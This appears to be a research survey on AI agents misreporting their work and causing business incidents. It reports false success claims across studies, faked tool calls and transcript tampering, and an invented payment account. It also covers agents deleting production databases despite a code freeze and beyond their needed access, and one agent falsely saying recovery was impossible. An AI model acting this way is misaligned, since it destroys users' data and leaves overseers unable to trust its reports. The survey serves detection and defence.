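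| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new fix as running and healthy, but the health check described the older version |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories. The 11 subtypes also overlap, with 352 labels for 339 claims, so at most 13 claims have more than one subtype. The largest subtype is overstated completeness, with 110 claims.

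One of these cases involved a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a software project, that came from a contributor's own copy of the project.

1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed.
2. It uploaded the result and reported "Done."
3. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
4. The agent tried another upload under the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change.
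5. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the main project instead of the contributor's copy.
6. It uploaded the changes to the right place and confirmed that the pull request now contained them without conflicts.

The merge, the tests and the first upload were all real, but the agent wrongly inferred that together they amounted to what the user had asked for. An employee who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong.

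Clearing up such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. The team selected cases that a user had noticed and the agent had admitted, so false claims that nobody caught may fall into a different mix of categories. The 37.2% figure doesn't have this selection bias, but it gives a wrong count of pending tasks the same weight as a fix that never reached customers. The developers had also agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical of company staff.

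### What complaints can show about frequency

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of 20,574 coding sessions. A language model searched them for episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes, or about 3,640.

The 22.6% figure is not a share of sessions. Even if each of the 3,640 episodes came from a different session, they would cover only about 18% of sessions. The true rate of false reports could be higher or lower than that, because developers can't object to a false report that they believe.

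Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Objections of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so a growing share need not mean more false reports. The increase was not statistically significant when they analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Command-line sessions had a higher share of misreporting and became more common late in the period, so this shift may explain part of the trend.

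This study and the one by Yang and colleagues aren't independent. More than a quarter of the sessions in the larger collection came from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing to do delegated work as its user expected. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent misreported its actions, the fourth most common of 23 types of failure. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and the researchers say the Reddit data can't measure prevalence.

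They checked this by showing 73 experienced users short scenarios of the failures and asking which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Users also expected the more serious types of failure to be harder to notice, and misreported actions were among the types they rated both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 users rated each type, and many of them had never experienced the failure they were rating.

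The headline percentages in these studies are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different. The last column gives an estimate, based on the published counts, of how common false reports were among all the work studied.

| Study | Headline figure | Share of what | Share of all work studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Incomplete file reviews | 55% of runs |
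| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% with a false or unsupported claim | Sampled coding reports | 37% of reports |
| Advani | 45% to 47% false success | Failed airline and retail cases | About 10% of cases |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% misreporting | Episodes with an objection | Unknown |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% misreporting | Failures described on Reddit | Unknown |

The range from 10% to 55% reflects differences in the tasks, the models and the definition of a false report. A company whose agents handle short, routine cases can probably expect a rate nearer Advani's if its agents succeed about as often as his did. Advani's agents completed 78% of the airline and retail cases, which left fewer failures to misreport.

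### What developers disclose

Developers now acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues don't give rates for either behavior.

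In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model was considerably more honest than Opus 4.7, especially in agent work. The review is a secondhand account of tests that Anthropic ran on its own model. Mowshowitz also noted that the model had become somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, and suspected that Anthropic had removed some of the training for this because that training encouraged dishonesty.

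Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", which does not rule out old ones. Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models in OverclaimBench but still misled in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun rewarding admissions of failure in training. In runs where they left the review incomplete, these models still explicitly claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time and were misleading 93.6% of the time. The training may have helped without solving the problem, but OverclaimBench didn't include OpenAI's earlier models for comparison. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were about as likely as the others to mislead once they had left a review incomplete.

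### No intent required

An agent may claim to have read a document it never opened. Some researchers call this behavior deception. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, prefer the term "completion unfaithfulness", because a log shows what an agent did and wrote but can't establish what it intended. They call a report unfaithful if it claims that the agent completed the task as required but the log doesn't support that conclusion.

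Many false reports have simpler explanations than a plan to deceive. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the summary line, which showed how many files had been checked and that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean," although that line didn't show whether the program had found errors. A later check found a formatting error. Training that rewards apparent success, discussed earlier, could make such hasty conclusions more common without giving the model any aim to mislead.

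This doesn't prove that agents never deceive. But a company can measure how often an agent's reports don't match the log without knowing why the agent wrote them.

### Why a false report is worse than an admitted error

In Advani's data, agents completed about 779 of every 1,000 airline and retail cases. In another 103 they failed but claimed success, and in the remaining 118 they admitted failure or were ambiguous. If the agents reported all their successes as successes, a company would have 882 cases marked as done, 12% of which had actually failed.

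If checking a case takes five minutes, finding all 103 false successes means checking 882 cases, which takes about 74 hours. If the agents had made the same mistakes but reported them, staff could have checked only those 103 cases, which would have taken under nine hours.

A false report also stops other people from catching the error. A customer who hears that her refund is on its way has no reason to call again until it fails to arrive, and by then the agent has closed her case. In the earlier formula for uncaught errors, a false report lowers c without changing e.

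The report may also become a record that later agents treat as fact. The agent that miscounted the pending tasks had put the wrong total in the project's status file, so correcting it in the conversation wasn't enough.

### Comparing claims with the log

A company could ask another language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded, but this worked badly in Advani's tests. He tried five judge models with several sets of instructions, and none got an AUROC above 0.65 on the customer service runs, even when given the full task specification. The judges mostly responded to confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent's messages contained phrases asserting success, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

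A much simpler program did better than the judges. It weights each word and pair of words in a run, based on past runs with known outcomes, and adds up the weights. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If staff can check only a fixed number of cases, the program's picks contain four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge's. But it learns the wording typical of particular agents and tasks, so a company would need to train it on a set of its own failures. That wording may also change whenever the company switches models.

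FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checks a report's individual claims instead. It extracts the checkable claims, searches the log for evidence about each one, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. The researchers compared it with GPT-6 Astra given the log and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The table scales their results to a set of reports with 100 unfaithful claims.

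| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87 | 60 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9 | 16 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the difference, while the simple request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It once rejected an agent's claim that a software installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed, even though the installation normally creates it.

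These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the two studies differ. Advani used older models, asked for one verdict on each whole run, and looked for failed customer service cases rather than individual false statements. FaithDetector hasn't been tested on refunds or bookings, or in private company systems.

Any such check depends on what the log contains. In the kettle case, the payment confirmation showed the wrong name, so comparing the report with the log could show that the report was false. If the confirmation had shown only an amount, the report would have matched the log, and the company would have had to check the account directly. Even with the complete conversations, Yang and colleagues couldn't settle 56 of their initial 395 disputed claims, because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time.

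The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Some agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them.

Agents can also fail to report at all. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a test in which software let an agent continue only if its messages included a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The paper recommends treating an agent's progress reports as useful clues, but not relying on them alone when the software running the agent can record the same facts.

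### Reading the model's internal states

An agent's internal states, as well as the log, may provide evidence that its report is going to be false. These states are long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model's network produces as the model processes text. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on these numbers, and their system MCAIR uses it while the agent is still working.

1. At each step, it records the internal state at the last word or word fragment of the agent's input.
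2. It joins three parts into one list, z: the state at the first step, an average of the last two or three steps before the current one, and the state at the current step. The average gives more weight to later steps.
3. It turns z into a risk score between 0 and 1, using the same kind of formula as the whole-run confidence method described earlier.
4. If the score is above 0.5, it interrupts the agent and asks it to check whether the evidence supports its progress so far. It checks the final report in the same way before the user sees it.

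The first step is included because it reflects what the user asked for. Without it, the detector did clearly worse on all three models in the study.

Those models were Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, which are small and now old. The researchers gave them tasks with missing files or blocked sources, and similar tasks in which everything worked. The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge on each model. The risk score was already higher midway through runs that later ended with a false report.

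Part of this success may come from recognizing blocked tasks. All the false reports came from tasks that the agent couldn't complete as instructed, while many of the accurate ones came from tasks where every tool worked. A detector that only detected missing files would classify many of these runs correctly, but it couldn't distinguish an agent that was about to admit the problem from one that was about to hide it.

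However, the interruptions reduced false reports. The researchers tested them on two of the models with three sets of instructions. One urged the agent not to give up, one was neutral, and one asked it to report any failures and limitations.

| Share of runs with a false report | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B with MCAIR | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
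| Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Asked to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe the average reduction as 40.6%, but this is a difference in percentage points, from about 57% to 16%. In relative terms, false reports fell by 71%. The tasks remained unfinished because the files were still missing.

A company can't use MCAIR with a commercial model that it reaches only over the internet, because the developer doesn't give customers access to the model's internal states, but it can still change the agent's instructions. Compared with neutral instructions, asking the agent to report failures and limitations cut false reports by about a third for Gemma3-12B and by more than half for Qwen3-8B, though roughly one run in three still ended with a false report.

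## What went wrong in the documented cases?

Most of what outsiders know about the best-known agent failures in companies comes from blog posts, social media and press reports, often written by people with an interest in who gets the blame. These cases became public because somebody saw the damage or chose to publish it, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. The same questions apply to each case: what the agent assumed and what was true, what it did and what its access allowed, what it reported, who noticed, and how much the company lost and recovered.

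### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment was called Project Vend, and the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic employees, over Slack.

In its clearest hallucination, the agent for a time told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did. The agent also quoted prices for metal cubes without using its search tool to check what they cost. It then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

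On March 31, the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' cartoon address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

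Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode. It acknowledged that parts of the setup were misleading, because the agent had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The employees noticed the false claims quickly, and the shop was small, so little was at stake.

Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes better results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a product request. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the checking procedure one of its most effective changes. However, the company also introduced newer models, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, so it's unclear how much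 any one change helped.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The chief executive refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

The newer models still made confident mistakes. An engineer asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and the chief executive agent enthusiastically drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. They dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

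In another incident, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the chief executive agent. The shopkeeper accepted this and later announced that the colleague himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reverse the decision.

Employees often tried to trick the agent, so some of its later errors are better evidence that people could manipulate it than that it made things up unprompted. As Anthropic describes it, the agent invented the payment account without being tricked, so this is probably the best example among these cases of an agent inventing a business fact and acting on it.

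### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the software platform Replit. The app used a database of business contacts. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was complaining about made-up data and unwanted changes. He had also told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing.

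On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. Dhaka Stream reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database and wrote that this "should never be possible." He offered Lemkin a refund and, as SFist (2025) reported, announced that Replit would separate development and production databases.

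When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that nothing could undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly.

The agent's false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on data he could still recover. The *SaaStr* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also lists fabricated test results and fake data.

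The agent's claim about the rollback is a fairly clear hallucination. It is much less clear what the agent took to be true when it deleted the database. It later wrote that it had "panicked", which doesn't identify any fact it got wrong. The deletion is therefore better evidence that the agent disregarded an instruction than that it hallucinated.

### PocketOS and its missing reservations

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

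An agent used a credential with wider rights than its task needed. One request deleted PocketOS's production database, along with the backups stored in the same volume, in nine seconds.

Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. He posted his account about 30 hours later, when he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment service was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

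Railway's later account sounds very different. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote on the company's behalf that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data." Reading the accounts in chronological order resolves much of the apparent conflict.

| Account | Time | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Crane's long post | About 30 hours after the deletion | Three months of reservations missing |
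| Crane's later post | April 27 | Recovered, according to a message from Railway's chief executive |
| Abdelwahab | After the recovery | "All their data" restored |

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) includes the later post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full." Crane confirmed the recovery there but didn't say how complete it was. The claim that all the data was recovered therefore comes mainly from Railway, which had a reputation to protect. Restoring Friday's database also wouldn't by itself have added the bookings that PocketOS's customers took over the weekend, or undone Saturday's disruption.

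Some summaries were never updated. An entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, still refers to "significant data loss." The entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated April 27, and its summary is labeled as AI-generated.

Accounts also differ on the date of the deletion. *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a blog post, gives April 25, while the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry gives April 24. April 24 is almost certainly right. Crane mentions an announcement that Railway made on April 23, "the day before our incident", and writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, which matches April 24, 2026.

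The agent couldn't see the facts that determined whether the deletion was irreversible. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but requests like the agent's took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on April 13, a Railway employee told another customer that such deletions were permanent. Railway also kept offsite backups for disasters, which presumably made PocketOS's recovery possible. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the agent's.

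The PocketOS case looks like a good example of a confident error. If the agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, it treated a guess as fact and deleted the volume without asking. But the evidence for that assumption comes from the agent's own explanation, which it wrote after the deletion.

### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. GeekWire's summary of their account says that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

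Amazon responded in a blog post, blaming "user error" and misconfigured access controls. It called the outage brief but did not say how long it lasted. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. The company still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

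The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", The Decoder reported. This explains how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic fix. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for comparison.

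Neither account identifies a fact that the agent got wrong. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair when nobody is using it. The agent may have thought this one was idle, it may have known that customers relied on it and underestimated the disruption, or it may not have taken disruption into account at all. Outsiders can't tell which without a log of what the agent wrote beforehand, so the outage is a poor example of hallucination.

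Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the four involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

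Here, though, the engineer acted on the agent's answer, as Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot, and having a person involved did not stop the error. The extent of AI's role is also in dispute. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the problem. Amazon maintained that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents.

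### Two stories without names

The earlier stories of the drinks manufacturer with too many cans and the customer service agent with too many refunds both come from a single CNBC article. Other outlets that repeat them, such as Știrile ProTV, add no evidence. Because the stories name neither company, outsiders cannot question the companies or check their logs, financial reports or customer complaints.

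The drinks system mistook new holiday labels for a sign of an error, and it evidently had enough access to start production runs. The story doesn't establish what the system reported, how long the runs continued or what they cost.

It also doesn't establish that the system was an AI agent in the sense used here. Factories have long used image recognition to inspect products, and a conventional program could misread a label and trigger a fixed reordering rule. That would be an automation failure, but it would reveal little about language models that choose their own actions.

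The refund agent that IBM described could evidently grant refunds on its own, but it is less clear why it broke company policy. It may have interpreted the policy correctly and broken it to get good reviews, which would not be hallucination, or it may have wrongly inferred from the reviews that the policy had changed.

To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how the reviews reached the agent. A deployed language model doesn't normally learn from reviews on its own, so the company must have added them to the agent's instructions or memory, or used them in further training. If they were added to the instructions or memory, the agent's notes might show how it interpreted them. Further training could change the agent's behavior without leaving such notes.

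Both stories are plausible, but they can't support any estimate of how often such errors happen or how much they cost.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Two of these cases became famous partly because the agent seemed to confess. Replit's agent called its conduct a "catastrophic failure of judgment." After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing."

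When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates a likely answer word by word, as it does with any other text. It bases the answer on the conversation, which includes the agent's instructions and a record of its tool calls. If the question is angry, an apology that lists broken rules is a very likely answer. Nothing in this process makes the stated reason match the computation that led to the deletion.

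Lemkin asked Replit's agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained much of the answer, so the agent could produce a convincing admission just by agreeing with him.

Different parts of the PocketOS reply deserve different amounts of trust.

| Claim in the agent's reply | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Its rules told it not to guess and not to run certain destructive commands without a request | Read the rules |
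| Nobody asked it to delete anything | Read the conversation |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | Search the log of tool calls |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Look for that assumption in text written before the deletion |

Crane writes that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. But the agent exaggerated when it said it had violated "every principle" it was given. The rule it quoted against destructive commands applies to commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The deletion did violate the purpose of that rule, and probably the rule against guessing.

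The last claim in the table matters most for deciding whether this was a hallucination, and it is the hardest to verify. If the agent had written "this volume is only used for testing" before it sent the request, that would be fairly good evidence of a false belief. The same sentence is weaker evidence when written after the deletion, because the conversation then contained the outcome, and a mistaken assumption is an obvious way to explain it.

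Project Vend provides the clearest example of an agent giving a false explanation for its own failure. After the shopkeeper agent realized it was April 1, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team said that someone had modified the agent to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to puzzled employees and went back to work. If Anthropic had relied on this explanation, it would have recorded a prank as the cause of a failure that it still can't explain.

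An agent's answers can still help an investigator. When Greenblatt asked his agent about the unusable machines, it correctly explained that the setup script had failed, which he could confirm. An explanation given afterward helps most in finding the relevant part of the log and least in determining the agent's motive.

Engineers can better identify the cause by rerunning the agent. Suppose they restore the conversation to the moment before the deletion and let the agent continue 100 times in a copy of the system, and it deletes the volume in 40 runs. They then add one sentence stating that the volume holds the production database and repeat the test, and the deletions fall to 2. That would suggest that the agent made most of the deletions because it didn't know what the volume held. If it still deleted the volume in 38 runs, the missing fact would explain very little, regardless of what the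 agent said in its confession. These numbers are invented, and none of the accounts of PocketOS or Replit mentioned here reports such a test.

### Which cases involve hallucination?

The payment account in Project Vend is the strongest example. The advice from Amazon's outdated wiki is another good one, although a person acted on it. PocketOS is probably a third, but that depends on an explanation nobody has publicly confirmed. The drinks case involves a misread input, but the evidence is limited and the system may not have been a language model.

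The AWS outage and the refund agent are poor examples of hallucination, because no account identifies a fact that either agent got wrong. The Replit agent's deletion is also a poor example, but its later claim that a rollback was impossible is a better one. In the table, "not reported" means the accounts discussed here don't mention the problem, though it may still have occurred.

| Case | False belief | Disregarded instruction | Excessive access | False report |
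|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Yes: payment account, "Sarah" | Not reported | Not reported | Yes: invented visit and meeting |
| Replit and SaaStr | Unclear for the deletion | Yes: code freeze | Yes | Yes: claimed that rollback was impossible |
| PocketOS | Probably, by the agent's own account | Yes: rule against guessing | Yes | Not reported |
| AWS outage | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
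| Amazon's retail website | Yes: outdated wiki | Not reported | No: an engineer acted | Not reported |
| Drinks manufacturer | Yes: new labels | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |
| Refund agent | Not reported | Yes: refund policy | Unclear | Not reported |

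## Where is the risk greatest?

The best-known agent failures are deleted databases, but companies have to compare all the jobs they might give an agent, including those that have never caused a public disaster. The expected loss from a job depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much it can access, whether the company can undo the action, how long the error goes unnoticed and how many times the agent repeats it.

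### Five factors

For one kind of error, the expected loss is roughly

e × r × t × a × c.

Here *e* is the chance that the agent starts making the error, *r* is how many times a day it repeats the error, and *t* is the number of days until someone notices. Each wrong action affects *a* accounts, and *c* is the cost per account that the company can't recover. The table compares two invented examples.

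| | Misread discount rule | Deleted customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the error | 2% | 0.1% |
| Wrong actions before someone notices | 3,000 (50 a day for 60 days) | 1 |
| Accounts affected by each action | 1 | 5,000 |
| Unrecoverable cost per account | $10 | $200 |
| Loss if it happens | $30,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **$600** | **$1,000** |

If someone checked the invoices after one day, the expected loss from the discount error would fall to $10. Noticing the deletion sooner would help much less, since the damage happens in one action. A good backup could reduce the cost of the deletion to $2 per account and the expected loss to $10, but it wouldn't recover money the company never billed.

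### Five jobs compared

The table below compares five jobs on four of the five factors. It omits the fifth, error rate, because no study cited here measures it for all five jobs on a common scale. The ratings are judgments and assume that the company has added no special safeguards.

| Job | Reach of one error | Can the company undo it? | Time until someone notices | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
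| Running production systems | Every customer | Only with separate backups | Minutes | Low, because the damage stops work |
| Making payments | Up to the balance the agent can spend | Sometimes, if the recipient or bank cooperates | Days to weeks | High |
| Updating customer records | Usually one customer, sometimes a whole table | Usually, once someone finds it | Weeks to years | Very high |
| Making promises to customers | One customer | Partly, since the promise may bind the company | Until the customer claims | High if many ask the same question |
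| Read-only research | Nothing directly | Yes, until someone acts on it | Varies | Low |

The risk is greatest in production systems, where one command can affect every user. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this risk depends on the agent's access. The study rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, nearly all with a matching version that lacked only the suspected hazard. In its version of the Replit incident, an agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests, which recreate a database table. The agents wiped the live database's records in about half of the runs when the tests shared that database, but in none of the 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

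Payments carry the second-greatest risk because the money may be impossible to recover. One of the recreated incidents was a $441,000 wallet transfer, although none of the five current models repeated it. A firm spending limit would move payments down the list, since an agent that can refund at most $50 can't lose much in one mistake.

Errors in customer records are usually smaller, but they last longer and can have effects that the agent doesn't see. *World of Workflows*, a 2026 benchmark for enterprise software, gives the example of an agent that assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The assignment is valid, but it triggers a background process that removes the employee's security clearance. The agent would find out only if it looked up the clearance.

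A wrong promise costs a company nothing until a customer relies on it, as Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot, and many customers never make a claim. Research carries the least risk because a person still has to act on the result. It can still do harm, as the outdated advice at Amazon showed, and an agent can also read things it shouldn't. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals, which led to an official investigation in September 2026. When the researchers rebuilt the incident, the models used a saved sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs.

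This order reflects the likely size of a single loss. Over a year, record updates could cost a company more than production work, because there are so many of them. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, which suggests that most agent work carries little risk of a sudden, permanent loss.

### Cyera's count of incidents

Incident reports offer a partial test of this order. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the data security company Cyera started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and judged 344 relevant to companies. In 188 of those, an AI system directly harmed the company's production systems without any attacker. They classified 137 cases as real-world damage, meaning damaged systems, lost money or unauthorized actions in a user's name.

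Their article gives two sets of figures for the types of damage.

| Type of damage | Count in the text | Count in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| **Total** | **137** | **138** |

Deletion accounts for 47% of the damage in the article's text and 50% in its chart, but the four types of damage rank in the same order in both. The discrepancy in the main categories is larger. Halamish and Tokarev list 137 cases of damage, 59 failures of access control and 22 exposures of data or secrets, which add up to 218, or 30 more than the total of 188 incidents. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but the article doesn't say so.

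Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the reports before people reviewed them. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the reviewers changed the model's decisions or disagreed with each other. Some of their examples have little to do with agents in the sense used here, including robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers, and a publicly accessible database of customer records from a Sears chatbot.

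The study's biggest limitation is that nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Sixty-five deletions would be far more worrying in 10,000 agent runs than in a billion. Coding agents caused most of the deletions, but this may be partly because they are used so much. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data.

Cyera also has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. However, Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University found a similar pattern. In their catalog, 72 incidents caused harm in actual use, 62 of them without an attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, or 44%. They also used language models to label incidents, but one researcher checked 30 at random and agreed with every label for the attacker and the cause. Both teams relied on public reports and counted some of the same famous cases, so their agreement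 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

These figures support putting production systems first but provide little evidence for the rest of the order. Financial harm is Cyera's smallest category of damage, which could mean that agents handle payments safely or that few companies let them handle payments at all. Cyera has no category for wrong promises.

The labels also don't show how many incidents began with a false belief. Wang, Alam and colleagues considered 199 incidents suitable for rebuilding. They attributed only 6 of these to fabrication, in which an agent states false facts that someone relies on. Another 25 involved a wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount. Many of those 25 would count as agent hallucinations under the definition used here, since the agent misjudged what it was acting on.

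### Did incidents follow autonomy?

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting in December. They argue that the rise followed the arrival of autonomous coding tools in companies, and that the change was in how much the agents were allowed to do, "not how smart the models were."

The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. More people were using agents, and more people may have reported deletions after a few became famous. Better models also gave companies a reason to grant more autonomy, so the effects of better models and greater autonomy are hard to separate. Claude Code, one of the tools they name, was already working unattended for long stretches in September 2025, according to Anthropic's data.

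Such comparisons can be misleading, as a registry of 487 events shows. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) examines 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. The share of records with actual harm rose steeply with the agent's autonomy. The last column, calculated from the paper's published counts, suggests why.

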